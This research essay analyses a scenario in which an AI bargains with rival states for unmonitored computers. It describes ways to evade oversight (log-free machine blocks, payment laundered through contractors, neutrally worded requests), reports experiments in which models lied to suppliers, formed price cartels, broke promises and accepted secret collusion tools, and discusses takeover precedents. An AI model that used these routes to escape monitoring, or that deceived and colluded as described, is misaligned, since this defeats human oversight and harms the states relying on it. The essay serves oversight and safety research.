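Suppose the developer's records show that on 3 March, A's ministry moved 400 machines to a mode without logs. The contract allows this for secret work, so the developer's staff see no cause for concern. The ministry's records show that the minister ordered the change on security advice, and a separate file shows that the AI drafted that advice. The developer's staff can't see the advice, and the ministry's staff don't know that no other customer doing similar work has ever asked for this mode.

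Someone with access to both sets of records could also compare the computing A used with the work it recorded. A thousand machines running for a 30-day month provide 720,000 machine-hours. If the ministry's logged tasks add up to 612,000, 15% of the time is unaccounted for. Idle machines or careless record-keeping could explain the gap, but an auditor who sees only one of the figures won't notice it.

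Forethought recommends that developers tell trusted outsiders who is using an AI, for what purpose and with how much computing power. It also recommends that reviewers read logs alongside each user's role and duties, because some misuse shows up only over many sessions. Both proposals depend on the customer's cooperation. If A runs its own copy of the model on its own machines, the developer may have little record of its use beyond an invoice, and an auditor would need a legal right to enter the ministry.

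### Nobody who sees both factions

Reading the AI's conversations with both A and B would show whether it was bluffing about a rival offer or promising its help to both. No one in A or B can read both sets, so the AI can tell each faction whatever is most persuasive.

The developer comes closest to overseeing both sides, because it supplies both states. But A and B would each insist on keeping their war plans from a company that also sells to the enemy. The developer might also prefer not to learn that its AI offers to change sides, and it could lose both customers if it told one about the other.

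An outsider could see some of the evidence by reading only the requests for changes in settings, without reading anybody's war plans. If the AI approached both ministries in the same month, both might ask for machines without logs, and the two requests might share odd phrases because the AI had drafted them. A and B would both have to trust the outsider, and the developer would have to pass the requests on.

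### Staff with no protected way to report

The minister probably can't switch off the logs without engineers, and he can rely on their silence if they have nowhere safe to report. An engineer who tells a journalist about classified work may go to prison, and one who tells B may be charged with treason. A complaint to the ministry's inspector reaches the minister. Engineers may also believe the official explanation, since they often change logging settings for ordinary reasons.

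Her evidence is good because she knows who gave the order, when it came and how it differed from normal maintenance. A legislative committee could use her account if the law let her go to it directly. B is unlikely to get her account unless she defects.

Forethought treats whistleblower protection as a last resort when other kinds of openness fail, and recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report serious dangers, but it would not cover an engineer in A's defence ministry, who works for the developer's customer.

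Protecting engineers also doesn't help if there are none. Forethought warns that AI could develop weapons without human workers who might object. Likewise, if AI systems administer the ministry's computers, the minister can give the order to one of them, and the AI making the offer may control the record of it.

### The arrangements of late 2026

Nobody designed the main oversight arrangements of late 2026 with a private offer in mind. Most of them put duties on AI companies, so they would be more useful if A and B were rival companies than if A and B were states.

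| Arrangement | Who has duties | Government or military use | What a rival state could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside AI companies | Anthropic, with a matching promise from OpenAI | Only what the developer itself can see | Nothing, unless the evaluators publish it |
| White House accord | Six American companies | No duties for government customers | Only what the companies publish |
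| State laws such as Illinois's SB 315 | AI developers | Beyond a state's power to regulate at federal level | Only what developers publish |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Developers that sell in the EU | Exempt if the use is exclusively military or for national security | No right to see anything about a neighbour's use |
| US–China dialogue | The two governments | A pledge to involve people in major military actions | Only what the other side chooses to send |

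#### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the company was opening its safety practices to outside evaluators (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes the access as equivalent to an employee's. The evaluators should be able to check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents and examine a model's alignment during training. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*.

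If A were an AI company, such an evaluator might notice that a block of computers had no logs. But Forethought worries that executives will get access that their employees lack, and an outsider with an employee's access would lack it too. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* lists criticisms of Anthropic by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin, including that a compliance framework the company adopted alongside its main safety policy has no binding provisions on models it uses internally. If Calvin is right, that framework would do little about a deal between a company's leaders and their own AI.

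When A is a state, the evaluator can't see what the model says to A's minister on the ministry's own machines. He could still help by finding out during training that the model tends to bargain for its freedom.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies promised internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor and an independent board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes.

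CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to have the internal team and the auditor in place by 31 December. They also agreed to set minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027 and to aim for the board committees to meet by then.

The independent committee is the accord's most useful protection against a chief executive who has made a private deal, because its members should be able to act without his permission. The controls are less promising. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), companies must ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways." This wording doesn't seem to prohibit a chief executive from giving an AI an unmonitored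 block of computers, because he intends it to have that access. An alert auditor might still ask why the company's monitoring doesn't extend to that block.

Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single method of testing. If A and B had both signed it, each could hire its own auditor, and the two auditors would not have to compare findings.

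The accord also does nothing about leaders in government. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) explains that in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine advanced models before their release. This could restrain a company's executives, but if the AI approaches the government's own leaders, the people examining the model work for those leaders.

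#### State and European law

Anthropic backed state transparency bills including SB 315 in Illinois, SB 53 in California and the RAISE Act in New York, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*. Such laws can impose requirements on developers, but a state can't regulate the federal government's own operations, so they would not cover an AI's offer to the Pentagon, let alone one to a foreign ministry.

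Amodei now thinks transparency laws are not enough. He wants qualified third parties to test models for several dangers, including loss of control, and a government agency to have the power to block or withdraw models. Such an agency would be a much stronger check on a company. But it would be part of the government, so it could restrain A's leaders only if they couldn't dismiss its head or overrule it.

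The EU's AI Act empowers the European Commission to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and to test the models. However, the Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If A were an EU member, the Commission might learn from the developer that the model tended to make secret offers, but it would have no right under the Act to see what A's generals had discussed with the model.

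#### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China are the only real pair of rivals in the table. At their September 2026 summit, they agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and to set up a channel to warn each other about serious incidents. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected them to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that public statements didn't cover who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert.

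Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He described no way for either side to check on the other. The Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), reports that Xi called on both countries to ensure that AI always stays under human control.

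The leaders' statements come closest to a cap of all these arrangements, because two rivals have each endorsed a limit on what AI may do. But a side offer could comply with the military pledge, since A's generals could use the AI's secret plans, order the attack themselves and truthfully say that people had made every decision. The deal would violate Xi's broader principle of human control, but B would still have to find out about it.

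The incident channel has a similar weakness, since A's leaders won't use it to report their own bargain. The consultant Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on when to notify each other. Those rules might lead a company to report the deal to A's government, but A's government already knows about it.

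The channel could be more useful if A refused the AI's offer. A would then have an established way to warn B, and B might be less likely to suspect a trick if the two sides already exchanged such messages. But the experts who spoke to VOA expected alerts about AI agents breaking into computer systems, or accidents that caused serious physical or economic harm. A refused offer is neither, so the two governments would have to agree in advance that an attempted bargain counts as an incident.

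## What present AI systems have been seen to do

To make its bargain work, the AI would have to win over A's leaders, tell A and B different things, and help A break an agreement. Researchers have tested AI systems for behaviour like each of these, mostly in short games and simulations with other AI systems or paid volunteers. No published test has had an AI deal with two real factions.

### Persuading people

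The strongest results are on persuasion. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers to rate their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchange messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for 14 minutes, and then rate the proposal again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a neutral chat did, and the AI systems moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

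The AI systems seem to have won by producing more text. Their replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and whether the claims were true made little difference. Volunteers were also very poor at noticing false claims.

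In another of the experiments, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

These volunteers had little at stake and nothing to trade, so the experiments tested persuasion, not bargaining. A minister, by contrast, would have advisers and could take a week to think. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points straight after the conversation to 1.9 points when Hackenburg and colleagues asked again five to ten months later. This fading would matter much less if the AI needed only a few unwatched hours than if it needed A's goodwill for years.

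### Promises in a board game

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once. Nothing enforces the players' promises, just as nothing would enforce A's deal with the AI. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had language models play France and measured how often they broke promises. The average rate ranged from 35.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 51.2% for Kimi K2. The four models they tracked broke 10% to 30% of their promises to stay neutral, but 60% to 78% of their promises to join an attack or support another player's units. A would be relying on a promise of active help, the kind these models usually broke.

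The figures probably overstate deliberate betrayal. They come from eight games per model, judged by another AI, and a promise counted as broken if the model failed to act on it. Some of those failures may have been due to incompetence, since the game rejected between 6% and 14% of the models' orders as invalid. Betrayal is also an accepted part of Diplomacy.

Earlier models were worse at negotiating. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) found that OpenAI's o1 did worse at Diplomacy when it could negotiate than when it couldn't, and that models mostly proposed deals that benefited both sides.

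### Rival businesses

Commercial simulations are closer to the bargain with A because the models can trade as well as talk. In Vending-Bench 2, a test built by Andon Labs, a model runs a vending machine for a simulated year, negotiating with suppliers and setting prices (Epoch AI, *Vending-Bench 2*). In the competitive version, several models run machines at the same location and can email each other, trade and send money. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the models are told that their rivals are AIs but not which ones.

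In a July 2026 round, the models were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14 (Reece 2026, citing TechCrunch). It gave up one cent of a 65-cent margin to undercut the models that had kept to the agreement.

Claude Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all its runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. It noted that fixing prices might violate American antitrust law, but later moved towards similar schemes. It still didn't win the July round. TechFeed puts its final balance at about $7,000, behind GPT-5.6 Sol at about $7,400 and ahead of Kimi K3 at about $3,200.

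Models in these simulations have also lied to one party about their dealings with others. The fan site Claude World reports that Claude Opus 4.6 assured a supplier that it was buying "exclusively from you" while it ordered from others, and got a 40% discount. Claude Opus 5 invented quotes from competing suppliers. Both lies depended on the supplier being unable to see the model's other dealings. Faction A is similarly unable to check the AI's promise to help nobody else, or its claim that faction B is about to accept.

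According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 charged desperate competitors a steep markup for chocolate bars in a simulation. It also steered competitors to expensive suppliers and denied doing so several simulated months later. The denial is some evidence that a model can keep up a deception over a long run of events, but the model's competitors had none of the investigative powers of an intelligence service.

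Behavior varies between models from the same developer. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Opus 4.8 joined fewer price cartels than its predecessors, and found no deception or power-seeking. The model also earned much less and fell for fraudulent suppliers, so it is hard to tell whether it behaved better or was just worse at business. Two weeks later, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reported that the deceptive tactics had returned. Claude Fable 5 planned to turn a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulations at Andon Labs, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

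Claude Fable 5's plan resembles a bid for power over another party, but it was aimed at a vending machine's supply chain, and the model's task was to make money by the end of a simulated year. An AI that asked faction A for unsupervised computers would be planning well beyond its current task.

### AI systems that collude with each other

If A and B used different AI systems, the two systems might make a deal at the expense of both countries, as the American and Chinese systems do in *AI 2027*. The closest experiments are about pricing. In 2024, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer reported that language models acting as rival sellers kept prices above the competitive level, though they couldn't communicate. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes the set-up, in which two sellers each choose a price, see the market results and write themselves notes for the next period.

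*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) later found that this kind of coordination is fragile. Three patient sellers raised prices by 36%, but four raised them by only 11% and five by 3%. When language models competed against a simpler kind of learning program, coordination failed altogether. These results offer A and B limited reassurance, because their case involves only two AI systems, and even systems from different developers are more alike than a language model and a simpler learning program.

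High prices may not be evidence of a cartel. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) points out that sellers might charge too much because they misread the market, and that the test of a cartel is whether they would punish a member who undercut the rest. There is less doubt in experiments where the sellers can communicate. In one such experiment in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), AI sellers agreed to fix prices from the outset, although nobody had told them to collude. But *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) notes that these are small markets with fixed rules, often with only two sellers.

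### Accepting a secret advantage

One experiment closely resembles the side offer, except that the AI receives the offer instead of making it. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) placed four AI players in a game and offered one of them a secret tool, either a private channel to another player or a strategic hint that only the two of them would see. They told the player plainly that the tool was secret and unfair to the others. The player could decline without penalty. If it accepted, it chose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

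Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen2.5-72B, always refused. Zeng and Rudzicz then reworded the offer without changing the tool. The table shows how often some of the models accepted the private channel.

| Model | Described as secret and unfair | Neutral wording | Ethical concerns raised | Ethical concerns and possible penalties |
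|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 100% | 100% | 95% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 100% | 81% | 42% |
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100% | 100% | 3% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 58% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, also refused the offer when the wording described the tool as unfair and accepted it when the wording was neutral. This matters for a ministry that lets an AI administer its computers, because a request for "a faster server with less logging" is also worded neutrally.

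In a bluffing game called Liar's Bar, where players may challenge each other's claims about their cards, partners with a private channel cut their rate of challenges from 97.6% to 30.7%. Their scores rose from about 10 points a game to about 32. Nearly three quarters of their messages included a pact not to challenge each other. Only small open-weight models (models that anyone can download) played these games, so the scores don't show what a stronger pair could do.

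Many of the deals failed because the chosen partner refused. GPT-4.1 accepted the strategic hint every time but usually chose Claude Sonnet 4.5, which always declined, so only 3% of its attempts led to a working alliance.

### Private information and outsiders

An AI that plans A's wars would know many of the secrets of A's leaders and could threaten to reveal them. *Agentic Misalignment*, a 2025 Anthropic study, includes one scenario in which a model can blackmail an executive and another in which it can pass confidential files to a competitor. The second is quite close to a side offer, because the model would secretly be helping its employer's rival.

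*Narration-of-Thought* (2026), a paper on prompting models to reason about ethics, reran both scenarios on models from several developers. Every model refused to leak the files. In the blackmail scenario, the models refused or ran out of space partway through what looked like a refusal. These results are reassuring about those two scenarios, but both had been public for some time, and the paper concludes that a real test would need harder and less familiar ones. A model may have learned to refuse blackmail in this story but not elsewhere.

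OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed in 2026 that their AI agents had taken unauthorised actions outside simulations, on other organisations' computer systems. An agent that enters a system without permission isn't asking the system's owner for anything, so these incidents are better evidence of weak containment than of a tendency to bargain.

### Is it role play?

A sceptic can explain most of these results without supposing that any model has goals of its own. Diplomacy rewards betrayal, and the vending test scores a model on its final bank balance. Models were also trained on many stories about scheming merchants and treacherous allies, and may just be imitating them. The results on secret tools also fit this explanation. A model with a settled aim of gaining or avoiding secret advantages shouldn't switch from always refusing a private channel to always accepting it just because the channel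 is described in neutral terms.

An AI that is only playing a role can still do damage. For example, an AI acting out a spy story could persuade A's minister to switch off the logs. The experimenters' instructions also don't explain everything. When Zeng and Rudzicz stopped telling the models to maximise their points, all eight open-weight models accepted or refused the tools as often as before. But GPT-4.1's acceptance of the strategic hint fell from 100% to 14%, so the instructions matter a great deal for some models.

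Inconsistency between experiments may also be less reassuring than it seems, because a model that looks erratic across laboratories could still behave quite predictably in A. Most of the models in the secret-tool experiment gave nearly the same answer every time when the wording stayed the same, and a ministry gives its AI much the same instructions every day.

The sceptic has a stronger case about what happens after A accepts. A side offer is dangerous mainly because the AI would use its freedom to pursue long-term goals, and no experiment described here gave a model the chance to seek lasting autonomy. No model had to keep a bargain secret for months of real time from people trying to uncover it, either. A model with no lasting goals might win its block of unmonitored computers and then leave them idle. There is fairly good evidence that present systems will deceive and break agreements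 to win a game, but very little that they would want what the AI in this scenario asks for.

### A direct test

Researchers could test much of the scenario with two teams of three people competing for £100. Both teams consult the same AI through separate private channels, and both agree to keep its log switched on. A random draw with known odds decides the winner, and each team starts with a 50% chance. The AI can raise one team's chance to 90%, but if the other team discovers a secret deal in time, the cheating team's chance falls to 30%. A team that switches off the log pays £10, which represents the danger of freeing the AI.

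These figures match the starting case in the earlier calculation of whether A gains by accepting. The researchers would tell the teams the chance of detection and vary it between sessions.

| Chance of detection in time | Expected winnings if the team accepts | Expected winnings if it refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | £80 | £50 |
| 25% | £65 | £50 |
| 50% | £50 | £50 |
| 75% | £35 | £50 |

Teams that care only about money should accept at 25% and refuse at 75%. If many refuse at 25%, they may distrust the AI or dislike breaking their word. The researchers could tell these motives apart by guaranteeing the AI's help in some sessions and leaving it free to cheat in others.

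The AI might never make an offer, so the experiment needs two kinds of session. In one, a script makes the same offer to a randomly chosen team to measure how people respond. If 70% of teams accepted at one level of detection and 40% at another, about 40 sessions at each level would give an 80% chance of finding the difference. Four levels would take 160 sessions and 960 people, about a seventh of the number who took part in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues.

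In the other kind of session, the AI is free to say what it likes, and nobody mentions bargaining to it. Some of these sessions give it a private task that would go faster on unmonitored computers, and the rest ask it only to advise the teams. If it makes offers only when it has the private task, the experimenters have supplied the motive. If it makes no offers in 160 sessions under the same conditions, its true rate of making them is probably below 2%.

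The researchers, unlike anyone in A or B, can read both channels. They would see whether the AI invented a rival bid or sold its help twice, and whether a team that refused its offer warned the other team. In a longer version, the teams could return every week for three months, and the team outside the deal could question the AI about it. The AI's replies would be worth recording, because Zeng and Rudzicz found that some models denied having accepted a secret tool when only their public answer would be visible.

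For safety, the "unmonitored" computers would have to be cut off from the internet and secretly monitored. A capable AI might suspect this and behave well until it was sure the offer was real. People who would cheat for an extra £15 may also behave differently when a country is at stake, though former ministers and military officers would make better subjects than students. An experiment in which the AI offered secret deals would therefore be more informative than one in which it offered none.

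## Earlier agreements to limit payments to an outsider, and how they broke

Governments have agreed not to pay kidnappers, neighbouring states have agreed not to bid for each other's employers, and basketball teams have agreed not to overpay their players. Each group wanted to limit what its members gave to outsiders, who dealt with the members one at a time. None of these outsiders wanted freedom from supervision, so the cases are better evidence of how rivals behave under an agreed limit than of what an AI would do.

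### Ransoms

In June 2013, the leaders of the G8 (the United States, Canada, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan and Russia) rejected the payment of ransoms to terrorists and urged companies to do the same. In January 2014, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 2133, which called on all states to prevent terrorists from benefiting from ransoms or political concessions. Neither text set up inspections or penalties.

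A government that pays a ransom gets its own citizen home. Much of the harm falls on later hostages of every nationality, because the payment makes kidnapping more profitable and gives the kidnappers more money. Governments therefore face the same kind of prisoner's dilemma as A and B.

Four months after the G8 pledge, al-Qaeda's North African branch freed four Frenchmen whom it had kidnapped in Niger in 2010. Le Monde reported a ransom of more than €20 million, and the French government denied paying one. In July 2014, Rukmini Callimachi of the New York Times estimated that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had collected at least $125 million in ransoms since 2008, almost all of it from European governments, which sent the money through intermediaries and sometimes disguised it as aid. Several of those governments also denied paying. Much of the total was paid before the pledge, so it is stronger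 evidence that governments habitually paid in secret than that they broke the pledge, but the ransom Le Monde reported would have come after it.

Other governments could see the hostages come home, just as B could see A win a battle, but they couldn't see what had secured the release, and a government could credit diplomacy. The press reports brought no penalty because the pledge didn't include one. Refusing to pay had visible consequences. In 2014, the Islamic State group killed American and British hostages after freeing most of the continental Europeans it had held with them.

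### Kansas and Missouri

Kansas City lies on the border between Missouri and Kansas, and for years each state paid employers to move a few miles across it. The region gained few jobs from this. In 2019, Missouri passed a law to stop subsidising such moves if Kansas would do the same, and Kansas's governor, Laura Kelly, agreed by executive order that August.

This truce is the closest of these cases to the one between A and B, because it had only two parties and they were fairly evenly matched. It was also much easier to police, because a company that moves its headquarters has to tell its staff and customers where it has gone.

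The strain came from two sports teams that played on the Missouri side, the Chiefs (American football) and the Royals (baseball). In 2024, after local voters there rejected a tax to pay for the teams' stadiums, Kansas authorised bonds to cover up to 70% of the cost of new ones. Missouri responded in 2025 with an offer to pay up to half. That December, the Chiefs announced they would move to a new $3 billion stadium in Kansas.

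Kansas used a different kind of subsidy from the ordinary job incentives that had led to the truce, so it could make its offer without openly renouncing the agreement. A cap on "reduced supervision" might fail in the same way if A gave the AI something the cap didn't cover.

Missouri knew about the Kansas offer almost from the start, had a year to respond, and made a bid of its own. Early discovery did not restore the truce, and the team gained from having two bidders. If B discovers A's deal in time and then frees its own AI, the AI gains in much the same way. The truce was also better suited to routine office moves than to a football team, which neither state could replace if it left.

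### Joe Smith's hidden contracts

The National Basketball Association (NBA) caps what its teams spend on players so that rich teams can't simply buy the best ones. The cap for each of its 30 teams was $154.647 million in the 2025–26 season, although teams could exceed it at a price, according to The Independent's *Kawhi Leonard, LA Clippers and the alleged NBA salary cap circumvention*. The players' union negotiates these rules with the league, so the players have accepted the cap as a group, whereas the AI has not accepted any limit.

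In January 1999, the Minnesota Timberwolves had little room left under their salary cap and wanted to sign Joe Smith, who could have earned more elsewhere. They filed a one-year, $1.75 million contract with the league. CBS News' *Stern Rips Into T'wolves* reports that they also secretly promised him later contracts worth up to $86 million over seven years. According to the Associated Press, writing while the case was still in dispute, Smith was to play two further seasons at $2.1 million and $3.6 million, and his long contract would then pay between $40.6 million and $86 million, depending on his performance.

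Smith helped first and would get most of his pay years later. That may be why the two sides put so much in writing, since a player who has given up millions will want more than a verbal promise. The documents made the promise more credible, but they also left evidence for investigators. An AI that receives computers on the first day in exchange for its help has less need of a written promise.

Smith's agents quarrelled, parted ways and went to court, where one of them revealed the secret deal, according to Smith's account in Sportskeeda. The league began proceedings in September 2000, about 20 months after the deal. Associated Press' *Timberwolves violated salary cap rules* reports that the team's owner, Glen Taylor, told the commissioner there were "no side deals to show". An arbitrator ruled otherwise on 23 October, and Taylor then apologised. Smith later said he hadn't been involved, but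 ESPN carried a report that the arbitrator had found he signed the agreement in front of a team executive.

The league fined the team $3.5 million, cancelled Smith's contracts and took away five years of first-round draft picks, which are a team's best chance to sign promising young players (NBA statement of October 2000). The fine was about 4% of the maximum Smith could have earned under the long contract, so the lost picks were the heavier penalty. The league later returned two of them (Sports Illustrated, *Breaking Down Clippers’ Potential Punishments Over Kawhi Leonard Salary Cap Report*). Smith lost the money he had been waiting for, but he was playing for Minnesota again by the end of 2001.

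### The Clippers and Kawhi Leonard

The Los Angeles Clippers hid their payments better. In July 2019, Kawhi Leonard had just won a championship with Toronto and was free to choose a new team. His uncle and business manager, Dennis Robertson, asked several teams for benefits that the rules forbade, including part-ownership, housing and guaranteed endorsement income. This account comes from the *Summary Report of Independent Investigators Concerning the LA Clippers and Kawhi Leonard* (2026), which the law firm Wachtell Lipton wrote for the league. The player's side made the approach, as the AI does in the case of A, and it approached several of the teams bound by the salary cap.

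Leonard joined the Clippers. When the league asked about Robertson's requests, the team admitted that he had made them but denied agreeing to any. The league left the matter open until it had more evidence. It also began requiring teams to report every forbidden request, including those they rejected. In December 2019 it trained the Clippers' owner, Steve Ballmer, and his senior executives in the rules. Robertson kept asking, now for about $10 million a year. Wachtell Lipton found no evidence that the Clippers ever reported him.

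The team didn't pay Leonard directly. Over six days in June 2020, its head of business, Gillian Zucker, introduced Robertson to three companies that hoped to work for the team: Boingo, which builds wireless networks, Daktronics, which makes scoreboards, and Lockton, an insurance broker. By the end of August, all three had signed endorsement contracts with Leonard, and they eventually paid him $18 million. The only work investigators could confirm was that he visited a military base and signed some memorabilia. That summer, the Clippers also agreed to pay each company millions for consulting, and two of them received $10 million in advance. Daktronics told investigators that a Clippers executive had told it how much to pay Leonard, and that it had feared losing the scoreboard contract if it refused.

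A fourth, larger deal came from Aspiration, an environmental services company that sponsored the team and had received a $50 million investment from Ballmer. In 2022, it agreed to give Leonard $7 million in cash and $5 million in shares every year for four years, $48 million in total. Aspiration's executives had objected until they heard that the Clippers would send matching business back to them. The first draft of the resulting services agreement set aside $7 million a year, the same as Leonard's cash payment, before anyone had worked out what services the team needed.

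#### How the deals came out

Aspiration filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, according to CBS Sports' *Kawhi Leonard contract drama, explained*. Its list of creditors included a company that Leonard managed, to which Aspiration owed $7 million. In September, the journalist Pablo Torre described the endorsement deal on his podcast, more than three years after Leonard made it. The league then hired Wachtell Lipton, whose investigators interviewed 60 people and collected more than 200,000 pages of documents. They reached the three deals from 2020 only as they widened their inquiry, at least five years after the companies signed them.

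On 2 September 2026, the NBA fined the Clippers $30 million, took away five years of first-round draft picks and suspended Ballmer for a year. It will also monitor the team for five years, as PBA reports. The Clippers first called the investigation heavily biased, but less than two weeks later Ballmer accepted the penalties while still disputing some of the findings, according to ABC News' *Steve Ballmer backs down on NBA punishment* (2026).

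The penalties fell mainly on the team that had broken the cap. Leonard himself had to pay $700,000, less than 4% of what he received from the first three deals alone. CityNews' *NBA hits Clippers, Kawhi Leonard with punishments for salary-cap circumvention* (2026) reports that the league banned Robertson from all business dealings with it but let Leonard's contract stand. Leonard returned to Toronto and signed a two-year, $115 million extension, which a fan quoted in Swanson's *As the post-Kawhi Leonard era begins, the Clippers owe more* (2026) found insulting. An AI might lose even less than Leonard did from a deal's exposure, particularly if it had already copied itself elsewhere.

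#### What the Clippers' methods suggest about A

A could also pay through a supplier. It could leave all its own logs running and have a contractor operate the AI on unmonitored machines, then reward the contractor with a generous order for lorries. An inspector who checked only the ministry's computers would find nothing wrong. The NBA's rules forbade teams to arrange payments through sponsors, as Ballmer correctly explained on television, but the ban alone couldn't show whether a team had arranged one.

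The Clippers' files were also misleading. Zucker wrote in her introductory emails that each company had asked to meet Leonard, but investigators found no document to support this for the three companies in 2020. In the Aspiration case, she sent her email nine days after she offered to find someone to help structure the deal. Ballmer later cited that email as proof that the team had stayed out of it. Investigators found that the emails were misleading by comparing them with other people's records. For example, the papers for the company that would receive Leonard's money from the first three deals date from the day of Zucker's second introduction, before any genuine negotiation could have taken place.

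Most of the people who noticed something odd kept quiet. One Clippers executive wrote privately that he had always known the services agreement was "super shady", and that he was just doing as he was told. If each of 30 insiders had a 2% chance of talking in any year, as an earlier calculation assumed, a secret would last five years less than 5% of the time. The Clippers' deals stayed secret that long, which suggests that fewer people understood them or that insiders talk less often than assumed. We can't tell which from one case, but B shouldn't count on a defector from A.

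A small fine had already failed to deter the Clippers. In 2015, the league made them pay $250,000 for trying to arrange an endorsement for another player, a breach Ballmer called inadvertent.

### Cortés and his allies

Writers on AI takeover, including Shulman, more often cite the Spanish conquest of Mexico. It is an example of double-dealing but not of a broken agreement, because the peoples Cortés met had not agreed to limit what they gave him.

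Bernal Díaz, a soldier on Cortés's expedition, described the best-known instance many years later. In 1519, tax collectors sent by the Aztec ruler Moctezuma came to the Totonacs, a coastal people under Aztec rule, and rebuked them for receiving the Spaniards. Cortés persuaded the Totonacs to seize the officials, then secretly freed two of them that night and sent them to Moctezuma with assurances of friendship. The Totonacs had now rebelled and needed Spanish protection, while Moctezuma had reason to think that Cortés was on his side.

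An AI could similarly persuade A to break the cap, then tell B that it had tried to stop A. Once A had taken a step it couldn't undo, A would depend more on the AI, and B might trust the AI as an informant. This would work only until A and B compared what the AI had told them.

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) argues that a small force can sometimes conquer much larger ones with only a modest advantage in technology and cunning. Cortés landed with about 500 men. By his final assault on the Aztec capital in 1521, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local allies. The Spaniards later broke their treaties with these allies. Kokotajlo suggests that an AI takeover might likewise begin as a war between human groups, one of which has AI advisers who end up as the real rulers. *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, a later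 talk by Kokotajlo, describes conquest as a process of persuading people to obey, in which each victory attracts more allies.

Kokotajlo wrote that he was not a historian, though he later added that he had read three large books on the subject and stood by his claims. The story of the tax collectors depends on the conquerors' own accounts, which historians have questioned. Cortés had defied the Spanish governor who sent men to arrest him, so he had reason to impress the king with his skill, and Díaz wanted credit for the soldiers. One commenter on Kokotajlo's talk traced a related story, that the Aztecs took the Spaniards for gods, to Francisco López de Gómara, who relied on interviews with returned conquistadors decades later.

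The allies also had their own plans. Another commenter cited *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, by the historian Matthew Restall, which describes local peoples looking for partners against one another. Tlaxcala, the Aztecs' long-standing enemy, saw Cortés as a useful ally in a war already under way. According to the same discussion, the Spaniards treated Tlaxcala better than its neighbours after the conquest and left many local rulers in place for years.

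Tlaxcala's leaders may have understood their bargain quite well and got much of what they wanted from it, at least for a generation, but their descendants still lived under Spanish rule. A's leaders could knowingly make a similar choice, especially if they cared more about defeating B than about who would hold power in 50 years.

### How the cases compare

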